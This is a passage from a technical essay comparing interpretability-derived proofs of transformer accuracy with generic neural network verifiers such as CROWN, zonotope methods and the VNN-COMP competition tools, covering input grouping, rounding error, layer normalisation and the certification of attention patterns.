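An exact test of each class doesn't guarantee a good accuracy bound, because a single wrong answer makes the test reject the whole class. There are 2,080 classes, one for each pair of maximum and query, and the largest contains 262,144 inputs. The trained models for four numbers get an average of about 13,000 inputs wrong. The bound would be zero if those mistakes were spread over all the classes, but it could be excellent if they were concentrated in a few. The program would need some way to set aside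 the inputs that the model gets wrong.

The five-number thought experiment shows how much the grouping of the inputs matters, because the relaxation is exact or effectively exact in every row and only the grouping changes.

| How the program groups inputs (idealised model, five numbers) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|
| By maximum and the positions that hold it | 0.039 |
| By maximum and query | 0.776 |
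| By maximum and query, dropping $m-1$ from the other positions where a class fails | 0.983 |
| As in the cubic proof | 0.984 |
| By maximum and its positions, with one further split at $m-1$ | 0.9999997 |

For a global accuracy bound, grouping the inputs well can matter more than using tight relaxations. Robustness verifiers rarely face this grouping problem, because a single counterexample in the region makes a robustness theorem false.

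### Architecture, task and weights

Part of the saving over brute force comes from the architecture alone. Running the model on one input takes roughly 50,000 operations. A program that first multiplies out the five tables then needs only about 650 operations per input to look up entries, compute a softmax over four scores and add up 64 logits. This reduces exhaustive testing from about $2^{40}$ operations to $2^{33}$. The separable test saves much more by replacing combinations of tokens with sums of separate minima. Both savings apply to any weights, even random ones, although the result for random weights would be a correct proof of poor accuracy.

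Grouping inputs by their maximum raises the idealised four-number bound from zero to one. A generic verifier doesn't do this on its own, but the accuracy theorem already contains a formula for the task's right answer, so anyone who writes the theorem down can derive the grouping with almost no extra work. It would be misleading to credit interpretability with this step, or to compare a hand-built proof that uses it with a generic verifier that must treat all inputs as one box.

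Gross and colleagues distinguish proofs based only on the architecture, which they say most verifiers use, from their own approach, which uses the learned weights. By this distinction, the cubic proof is closer to the verifiers' approach than its origin in interpretability suggests, because its main steps need only the architecture and the task.

Knowledge of the weights helps in a different way, by reducing the number of cases to check. The idealised calculation needed only one line of arithmetic for each number of smaller tokens, because the attention ratio between neighbouring integers is the same whether the maximum is 10 or 60 and doesn't depend on the query. Four cases replaced 946 boxes, and the two constants replaced 12,800 table entries. This simplification doesn't follow from any general fact about attention heads, and it would fail for a model that had memorised an arbitrary preference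 for each token.

Turning this simple description into a proof about the trained weights requires a bound on everything the description leaves out, which is why the sub-cubic proofs take much less computation than the cubic proof but give much looser bounds. In this example, understanding the weights makes a proof shorter, but no published result shows that it makes the bound tighter than a program could get with somewhat more computation. A researcher who understands the weights does know in advance which groups and simplifications are likely to work, while a program would have to find them by trial.

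Researchers could separate these contributions properly by giving a generic verifier the same 151 models and task-based groups, then adding facts from the explanation one at a time and recording how the bound changes. All three teams have released their code, and Gross and colleagues have also released their generated data, so the experiment would mostly involve connecting existing programs.

### Labour, reuse and running time

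Gross and colleagues used less than 1,000 processor-hours for all their experiments, including the training of hundreds of models. Human work was probably the larger expense. The project began with the simpler task of finding the larger of two numbers. Two members of the team then extended the early experiments to longer inputs and contributed much of the cubic proof. A colleague who is not listed as an author wrote the final version of one of its central arguments. The researchers chose such a small task partly because any verification project takes a lot of initial work, however fast the finished proof runs.

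They also point out that much of this effort went into making the bounds as tight as possible with as little understanding as possible. A cruder proof would have taken less work. Generic verifiers also required upfront work, since it took several research papers to develop the linear bounds on softmax attention, but that work is reused for every network anyone applies them to.

Reusing work narrows the difference in labour between the two methods. The team interpreted one model closely, confirmed the pattern in the others with summary statistics, and then used the same cubic program on all 755 models. Its bound varied little between seeds, so it didn't depend on a lucky choice of model. The labour per model was therefore modest for this family, but it would be much higher for a proof about one unusual network.

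The running times can be compared only roughly with those of the cubic proofs, which took under two minutes. At the speed Vertex-CROWN reached on small attention blocks, 946 boxes would take up to about a minute. α-CROWN would take between 24 minutes and an hour, and branch-and-bound would take three to four days. However, the blocks were different, and a trained Max-of-K model might need many more boxes.

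The rules for counting computation also differ. The operation counts for the interpretability-derived proofs leave out the search for matrix decompositions and gaps. The same rule would count only α-CROWN's final pass with its chosen slopes, not the search for them. On the small blocks where α-CROWN took between 1.5 and 3.7 seconds, plain CROWN took less than 0.2 seconds, which is roughly how long a final pass would take. For branch-and-bound, the rule would count only the work on the pieces of the final division, not the time spent choosing where to cut. A fair comparison should either include the search on both sides or leave it out on both.

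### Rounding errors

Neither side's published figures are complete proofs about the numbers a computer produces. Gross and colleagues set out what is missing from theirs. Let $b$ be the bound their program returns on a real machine. They would need to prove that rounding changes the program's result by less than some ε, and that it changes the model's own accuracy by less than some ε′. The guaranteed accuracy of the running model would then be

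$$b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon' .$$

They expect existing methods to be able to supply both limits.

The second limit needs care because accuracy is a count of correct answers, and a tiny change in a logit can reverse an answer when the margin is almost zero. One solution would be to certify a group only if its margins exceed a proved bound on the rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 64 and 128 are about 0.000008 apart, so a single rounding is negligible next to the idealised margin of 1.49. But errors accumulate over matrix products, and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between machines.

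The exponentials can also overflow. The idealised scores reach 77.9, and $e^{77.9}$ just fits into a 32-bit floating-point number. With 128 tokens and the same slope, the highest score would be 157, and its exponential would be too large. Vertex-Softmax avoids this by subtracting the highest score limit from every score before exponentiating, which leaves the ratios between the exponentials unchanged.

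Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state their theorems for real numbers and run their main experiments in ordinary floating point. They also describe a slower calculation in interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower limit on every result so that rounding can't invalidate it. Ataei adds an explicit rounding allowance to the bounds from his convex relaxation. Generic methods handle rounding better, but the same techniques would work for the interpretability-derived programs, which consist of table lookups, sums, exponentials and comparisons.

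### Using an explanation in a robustness proof

Conversely, an explanation can help prove a local theorem. The cubic proof already does this for changes of whole tokens, because its guarantee covers every input in a certified group. In the earlier example with a maximum of 50 and a query of 20, the program certified every possible third token except 49. An attacker could therefore replace the 12 and the 30 in the input 12, 30, 50, 20 with any of the 2,401 pairs of numbers from 0 to 48, and the answer would remain 50.

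An explanation could also restore relations between scores that a score box omits. In Max-of-K, the score is close to a query factor times a key factor. Suppose a perturbation can change the query factor by 10 per cent in either direction while two keys stay fixed at 50 and 49. Their scores start at 61.8 and 60.6, and each can move by about 6. Because they share the query factor, the scores move together, so their difference stays between 1.11 and 1.36 and the 50's share of the attention stays between 75 and 80 per cent. A score box bounds each score separately, which allows any difference from −11.0 to 13.5 and almost any share from 0 to 100 per cent.

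A program could also find this by bounding the differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. The explanation would be most useful when there are too many possible relations to try them all, because it would help in choosing which ones to keep.

The explanation could also suggest where to look for failures. In the idealised model with five numbers, the head favours larger numbers, so one can guess that the worst input is the maximum with four copies of the next-lower number. A verifier could test that guess before dividing the input region. If the explanation assigns a meaning to a direction in the model's internal vectors, such as one found by a probe, Ataei's certificates can bound how far a head's output moves along that direction. The explanation then supplies the property to be proved, and the verifier does not need the direction's meaning.

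These are possibilities, not experimental results, and they are more limited when perturbations are continuous. The account of Max-of-K describes 64 token vectors in a 32-dimensional space. A small ball around one of these vectors includes directions that lead to no other token, and the account doesn't cover how the head responds to them. A robustness proof must cover those directions, so it would still have to use the weights to bound the head's response.

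## Adding MLPs and further layers

The Max-of-K model has only one attention layer. An ordinary transformer block also normalises its vectors and passes each one through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and a language model stacks many such blocks.

Researchers first built generic verifiers for networks of ReLU units, so an MLP is a standard case for them. For interpretability-derived proofs, MLPs are harder than attention. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens, so a program can tabulate each token's effect and add up the entries. But the ReLU of a sum generally doesn't equal the sum of the ReLUs. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. The tables that reduced the computation needed for the cubic proof therefore don't extend through an MLP.

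### Heads that feed other heads

A second attention layer causes trouble for both kinds of proof. Let $z_i$ be the vector at position $i$ before the first layer and $y_i$ what that layer adds to it. Without normalisation or an MLP in between, the score of key $j$ in the second layer, before the division by $\sqrt d$, is

$$(z_i + y_i)\,QK^{\top}(z_j + y_j)^{\top} .$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The last, $y_i\,QK^{\top}y_j^{\top}$, combines what positions $i$ and $j$ each attended to in the first layer. Even if each attended to a single token, the score depends on four tokens. With a vocabulary of 64, there are 16.8 million combinations of four tokens, which is the number of inputs to the main Max-of-K model. The cubic proof saved computation because three distinct tokens were always enough. Its central lemma also requires that, for a fixed query, a key's score and value depend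 only on the token at that position (apart from the separate position factor). This fails once a key's vector carries information from other positions.

An explanation can still help if the first head has a clear function. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that writes into each position which token preceded it. Suppose a matching predecessor adds 10 to a key's score and any other token adds nothing. If the earlier head always gives at least 99 per cent of its attention to the preceding token, the right key scores at least 9.9. A wrong key scores at most 0.1, which happens when all the earlier head's remaining attention at that position falls on a match. The right key then gets at least 18,000 times the attention of a wrong one. If the guarantee for the earlier head is only 60 per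 cent, the bounds are 6 and 4, and the guaranteed ratio drops to about 7. With 20 wrong keys, the proof could then guarantee the right key only 27 per cent of the attention.

Generic verifiers lose precision in the same place. If the first layer's bounds make the second layer's query and key ranges twice as wide as they should be, the average gap of each McCormick plane in the second layer is four times as large. Shi and colleagues' certified radii fall sharply between one layer and three, which fits this pattern.

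### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The division is hard to bound because σ depends on the same coordinates as the number it divides. For example, if a vector has two coordinates, $x$ and $-x$, where $x$ lies between 1 and 2, its standard deviation is $x$, so the normalised vector is always (1, −1). A verifier that keeps separate intervals for the first coordinate and σ only knows that both lie between 1 and 2, so it concludes that the first normalised coordinate lies between 0.5 and 2. If the verifier's lower bound on σ reaches zero, it can't give an upper bound for that coordinate.

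Before the learned scale and shift, the $d$ normalised coordinates average zero and their squares add up to at most $d$, so none of them can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size, whatever the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into a verifier, where it stops the ranges from growing without bound as layers are added. The limit is weak, however. It is 27.7 for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, while a typical normalised coordinate has size 1.

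Several published certificates for deeper transformers apply to models that were changed to avoid the problem. Shi and colleagues removed the division from layer normalisation, and Liu and colleagues use the same simplified normalisation in their standard models. The transformers in the annual verification competition use batch normalisation, which is linear at test time because it subtracts a fixed average and divides by a fixed number. These certificates are sound for the altered models but don't carry over to a transformer with ordinary layer normalisation.

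How much normalisation complicates an interpretability-derived proof depends on where it is applied. In a one-layer model with normalisation before the attention, the vector at each position depends only on its token and position. A program could normalise all 64 × 4 = 256 possible vectors in advance and keep using tables, although the tables would no longer split into a token part and a position part. Normalisation just before the output divides every logit by the same positive number. Without the learned shift, this can't change which logit is largest, so a proof about accuracy can ignore the division. Between two layers neither shortcut works, because σ then depends on the outputs of the earlier heads.

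### Zonotopes

Linear relaxation isn't the only generic way through several layers. A verifier can also describe the possible values at each layer by a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes this as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving along each of several directions, called generators, by any amount between −1 and 1. In symbols, every number in the network has the form

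$$c + \sum_i g_i\,\alpha_i, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 ,$$

and different numbers can share the same $\alpha_i$. Shared generators record which numbers move together. In the earlier example of two scores that are always equal, both scores are $0.5 + 0.5\alpha$. Subtracting one from the other gives exactly zero, so the verifier knows that the two keys always get equal attention.

Linear steps are exact on a zonotope, but products are not. Multiplying $1 + 0.5\alpha$ by $1 + 0.5\beta$ gives

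$$1 + 0.5\alpha + 0.5\beta + 0.25\,\alpha\beta .$$

The last term doesn't fit the format, so the verifier replaces $\alpha\beta$ with a new, independent coefficient between −1 and 1. The resulting lower bound has the same average gap as a McCormick plane, 0.25, but the new coefficient lets later steps treat every use of the product as the same unknown.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) credits Gehr and colleagues with the first use of zonotopes on neural networks, in 2018. Bonaert and colleagues brought them to transformers in 2021 with the verifier DeepT. Liu and colleagues describe the multi-norm zonotope as the new part of DeepT. The coefficients of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, which suits a box of inputs. A multi-norm zonotope can also limit a group of coefficients jointly, for instance by their Euclidean length, so it can represent a ball of word vectors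 without enlarging it to a box.

However, generators accumulate with depth. If a verifier adds one new generator for each score, a layer with 12 heads and 20 tokens adds 4,800 from the scores alone. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that programs limit the number in practice by occasionally removing generators chosen by rules of thumb. To stay sound, a program has to replace the removed generators with independent uncertainty, so it loses some of the information about how quantities vary together that made the zonotope useful. CROWN's backward pass avoids the accumulation because it carries only a set of coefficients for each quantity it is bounding, but it has to choose linear bounds for every operation in advance.

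### Choosing planes throughout a deep model

The work of Liu and colleagues concerns that choice. Let $f_1$ be the McCormick plane that Shi and colleagues always used as the upper bound on a product of query and key coordinates, and $f_2$ the other upper plane. The lower of the two is a tighter bound than either, but it has a crease where the planes cross, and the number of flat pieces would multiply from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues write the crease as a ReLU:

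$$\min(f_1,f_2) = f_1 - \text{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2) .$$

A ReLU of $x$ is never below $\alpha x$ for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting this gives a single flat bound,

$$xy \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,f_1 + \alpha\,f_2 .$$

This is the same kind of blend that Huang and colleagues optimise. The ReLU adds a link to existing methods for choosing α in ordinary networks.

Liu and colleagues tried two such methods in a program called BuFFeT. The rule-based version computes the range of $f_1 - f_2$ and picks $f_1$ if the range extends further below zero than above it, and otherwise $f_2$. If the program bounds the two coordinates only separately, this range is always symmetric around zero, so the rule picks $f_2$. It can pick $f_1$ only where the program bounds the difference more tightly, for example because the query and the key depend on the same perturbed word. The optimised version adjusts every α to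 raise the lower bound on the margin, as α-CROWN does with its slopes, and stops once the bound is positive.

They tested both versions on classifiers with one, two, three and six layers and on TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four. There was one model of each kind for movie reviews and another for Yelp reviews, making ten models with 140 verification tasks each. Each task was to find the largest distance, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, that could be certified for one word's vector. With one layer, the new planes made almost no difference. With six layers, the rule-based version certified distances up to 1.8 times those of Shi and colleagues' method, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT the largest gain was a factor of about 2.7. These figures are best cases, not averages. The optimised version did worse than the old planes in only one of the 1,400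 tasks.

The extra precision takes much longer to compute. The table shows average times per task in seconds for the movie-review models.

| Model | Fixed planes | Rule-based | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.7 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |

The optimised version takes 65 to 97 times as long as the fixed planes on these models, and this ratio doesn't grow with depth. But the time for the fixed planes rises about 190-fold between one layer and six, so a model with dozens of layers would be slow to verify even without optimisation.

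Liu and colleagues found more modest gains in a smaller experiment on the three-layer movie-review model, where they fixed the distance and compared the lower bounds on the margin. Optimising the planes raised the bound by an average of 0.46 per cent of its original size, the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues raised it by 1.18 per cent, and both together raised it by 1.61 per cent. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which supports the view that the two methods correct different errors. Tiny gains in the margin are compatible with large gains in certified distance if the fixed distance was small, since there would have been little looseness to remove. Liu and colleagues compared their certified distances only with the method of Shi and colleagues, so the results don't show whether BuFFeT beats the zonotopes of DeepT.

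### Vision transformers in the annual competition

The competition's transformer benchmark shows what size of model its organisers and entrants consider a reasonable challenge. It contains two vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image. One has two layers and the other has three, and both have three heads per layer. Each has between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small, and classifies about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The task is to prove within 100 seconds that the model's answer stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255.

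The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and filtered its images. They discarded images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample and images that a plain CROWN-like method could easily verify, then kept 100 random images for each model. A tool's success rate therefore doesn't measure the share of images on which the model is robust. The filtering also weakens the penalty for unsound answers, because the organisers can show that a "verified" verdict is wrong only if another tool produces a counterexample, and few known counterexamples remain.

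In 2025 the benchmark was in the extended track, which was for problems that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. It is in the regular track in the 2026 statistics of Ladner and colleagues, although an overview in the same report still has it as extended. Five of the thirteen tools entered in 2026 do not have it on their lists of attempted benchmarks. One of them, Bright, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units.

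α,β-CROWN won overall in both years. PyRAT, which propagates zonotopes and supports transformers, came third both times. These places reflect the sum of scores over many benchmarks, most of them without attention, so they don't rank the tools on transformers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors. They name as a long-term goal that tools should have to output a proof whenever they declare a property verified. At present, anyone who relies on such a verdict has to trust the program that produced it.

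### Certifying what a head attends to

Generic verifiers usually bound a network's output, but Zhang and colleagues use one to test interpretability researchers' claims about a model's internals. Such claims often come from looking at attention patterns on individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues use the verifier to try to prove that a pattern persists when every token's vector changes slightly.

The simplest claim is that a head gives most of its attention to a particular key. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the program only has to show that every other key's score stays lower. If no layer normalisation comes before the scores, the difference between two scores is an exact quadratic function of the perturbation,

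$$\Delta(\alpha) = c + a^{\top}\alpha + \alpha^{\top}H\alpha, \qquad -1\le\alpha_k\le 1 ,$$

and it can never exceed

$$c + \sum_k |a_k| + \sum_k \max(0,H_{kk}) + 2\sum_{k<l}|H_{kl}| .$$

If this number is negative for every rival key, the claim holds throughout the region. The formula first subtracts one score from the other, which cancels whatever they have in common, and then takes a separate worst case for each remaining term. On a small model, the method certified as many cases as an attack failed to break, at all six radii tested. Its certified share was on average about 28 percentage points higher than CROWN's.

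For claims about amounts of attention, the program also uses the fact that the weights add up to one. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. These intervals alone allow the first and second weights to both be 0.5. But the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3, and the first exceeds it by at least 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues then examined two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Earlier interpretability work had labelled both as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier copy. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern every time and head 0.1 showed it 36 times. When each coordinate of the token vectors could move by up to 0.0005, the verifier certified head 0.10 on all 60 sentences and head 0.1 on only one. Inspecting single inputs had already separated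 the heads by 40 percentage points, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling this gap invisible to such inspection, but the certificates do show that head 0.1's pattern is much more fragile than its label suggests. When the coordinates could move by up to 0.002, the verifier certified neither head. By the paper's calibration, movements of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 per cent of the way to the nearest different token.

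Keeping the quadratic terms becomes impractical in deeper layers, because a product of two expressions with 64 generators each would create 4,096 new terms, and the next layer would multiply those again. The verifier instead linearises all the earlier layers at once around the original input, keeps the most important directions, and adds a remainder for everything it drops. In GPT-2 small's second layer, it was the only method tested that still certified more than 40 per cent of cases. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41 per cent of cases, while attacks failed on 91 per cent. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

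For these deeper models, the program estimates the remainder from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, so the results are not strict certificates. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, which is reassuring but isn't a proof. Zhang and colleagues also give a formula that bounds the remainder rigorously. On a four-layer test model, the rigorous value was at least 75 times the sampled one, so a fully sound version would probably certify far less.

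### An MLP that computes an integral

Proofs that start from an explanation have handled MLPs only on small mathematical tasks. One is modular addition, where a network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and outputs the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number $p$. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer for this task in 2023, but they left open how its MLP produced the required outputs. Zhong and colleagues described the MLP in a related model by running it on every input, which is brute force in the terms of the Max-of-K proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that such a description is as large as the function it describes, so it explains nothing and becomes infeasible for larger inputs.

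The paper's alternative is to treat the MLP as computing a numerical integral. An idealised version shows how this can work. The network represents each number as an angle, $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/p$ for some whole number $k$, and the logit for an answer $c$ should be largest when $\theta_c$ matches $\theta_a+\theta_b$. Let $u = (\theta_a+\theta_b)/2$. Suppose each hidden unit has its own phase φ, computes $\text{ReLU}(\cos(u+\varphi))$, and contributes to the logit for $c$ with weight $\cos(2\varphi+\theta_c)$. With many units whose phases are spread evenly around the circle, their sum approximates an integral that has an exact value:

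$$\int_0^{2\pi}\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(u+\varphi)\big)\cos(2\varphi+\theta_c)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) .$$

This is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Each hidden unit supplies one thin rectangle under the curve.

A proof can now bound the error of the rectangles instead of doing a calculation for every input. The slope of the curve is at most 2, and the curve is zero over half the circle. With 128 evenly spaced units, these facts limit the error to 0.078, compared with a peak of 0.67. The bound holds for every pair of inputs, and a program can compute it in one pass over the hidden units. For $p = 97$, brute force would run all 128 units on 9,409 pairs.

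The actual error in this idealised MLP is at most 0.0004, about 200 times smaller than the bound, because overestimates in some rectangles cancel underestimates in others. The bound adds up the worst case for each rectangle, so it ignores this cancellation, as happened with the structureless error in the Max-of-K scores. In a trained model, the phases are also unevenly spaced, and a wide gap between two of them would loosen the bound further.

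### Rival explanations of the same networks

The other follow-up used proofs to judge competing explanations. The task generalises modular addition to finite groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined. The group $S_5$, for example, consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one equivalent to doing them in sequence. There are 14,400 possible pairs, so brute force is easy.

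Two earlier papers disagreed about how trained networks do this. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argues that the network represents each group element as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices with its ReLU units, and converts the product back into an answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreates the experiments for $S_5$ and for $S_6$, the 720 rearrangements of six objects, and concludes instead that the networks use cosets, which divide a group's elements into classes of equal size. Sorting the 120 rearrangements in $S_5$ by where they send the first object, for example, gives five classes of 24. Where the combined rearrangement sends that object depends only on where the first rearrangement sends it and what the second does to that position. A network could combine several such partial facts to get the answer.

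Both papers gave plausible accounts, supported by several kinds of evidence. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that each left much of the networks' structure unexplained. It proposes a fuller account that unifies the two and uses it to construct interpretability-derived proofs of accuracy. The proofs strongly supported the account for a large fraction of the trained networks. The researchers examined the networks for which the proofs failed to give a bound and found that many worked differently than the account describes.

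A proof is a demanding test of an explanation here because it has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a large omission makes the bound useless. An ordinary experiment can confirm that a network contains the matrices or cosets an explanation predicts, even if other structure produces much of the network's behaviour. The examination of the failures matters as much as the successes because, without it, a failed bound could have meant either that the explanation was wrong for that network or that the proof was too crude.

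### The objection from scale

All these successes concern tiny networks on tasks with an exact formula for the right answer. Critics can fairly object that the proofs are subject to every limit of interpretability, and nobody has explained a large language model completely enough to build such a proof. A generic verifier can at least run on a network that nobody understands, though its bound may be useless. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explores crosscoders, which automatically break a model's internal vectors into simpler features, as a possible way to address this problem, but these features would still leave a remainder for the proof to bound.

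Gross and colleagues treat the quality of a proof as a measurement of understanding. If the best available proof of a given length gives a loose bound, the explanation behind it is incomplete, and it is useful to know how incomplete. The group-operation paper likewise describes its proofs as rigorous and quantitative evidence for an interpretation's completeness.

This answer works for researchers who want to test explanations. It doesn't help anyone who needs a guarantee about a large model, because measuring how little one understands a model doesn't show that the model is safe. Even as a measure of understanding, the bound also depends on the mathematician's skill. In the Max-of-K proofs, a better inequality turned a nearly worthless bound into a useful one, and the cubic proof gave the tightest bound apart from brute force while using little of the learned mechanism. A loose bound is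 therefore evidence of missing understanding only after a serious attempt to find a better proof with the same explanation has failed.

Automation could make such attempts less work. Two researchers used an AI coding agent to produce Vibecheck, a generic verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. A similar agent might write and compare many proofs for one explanation. It would also have to write the mathematical argument that each program's output is a valid bound, and a mistake in that argument would be harder to notice than a loose bound. The generated proofs would need a proof checker, or at least a comparison with brute force on models small enough to allow it.
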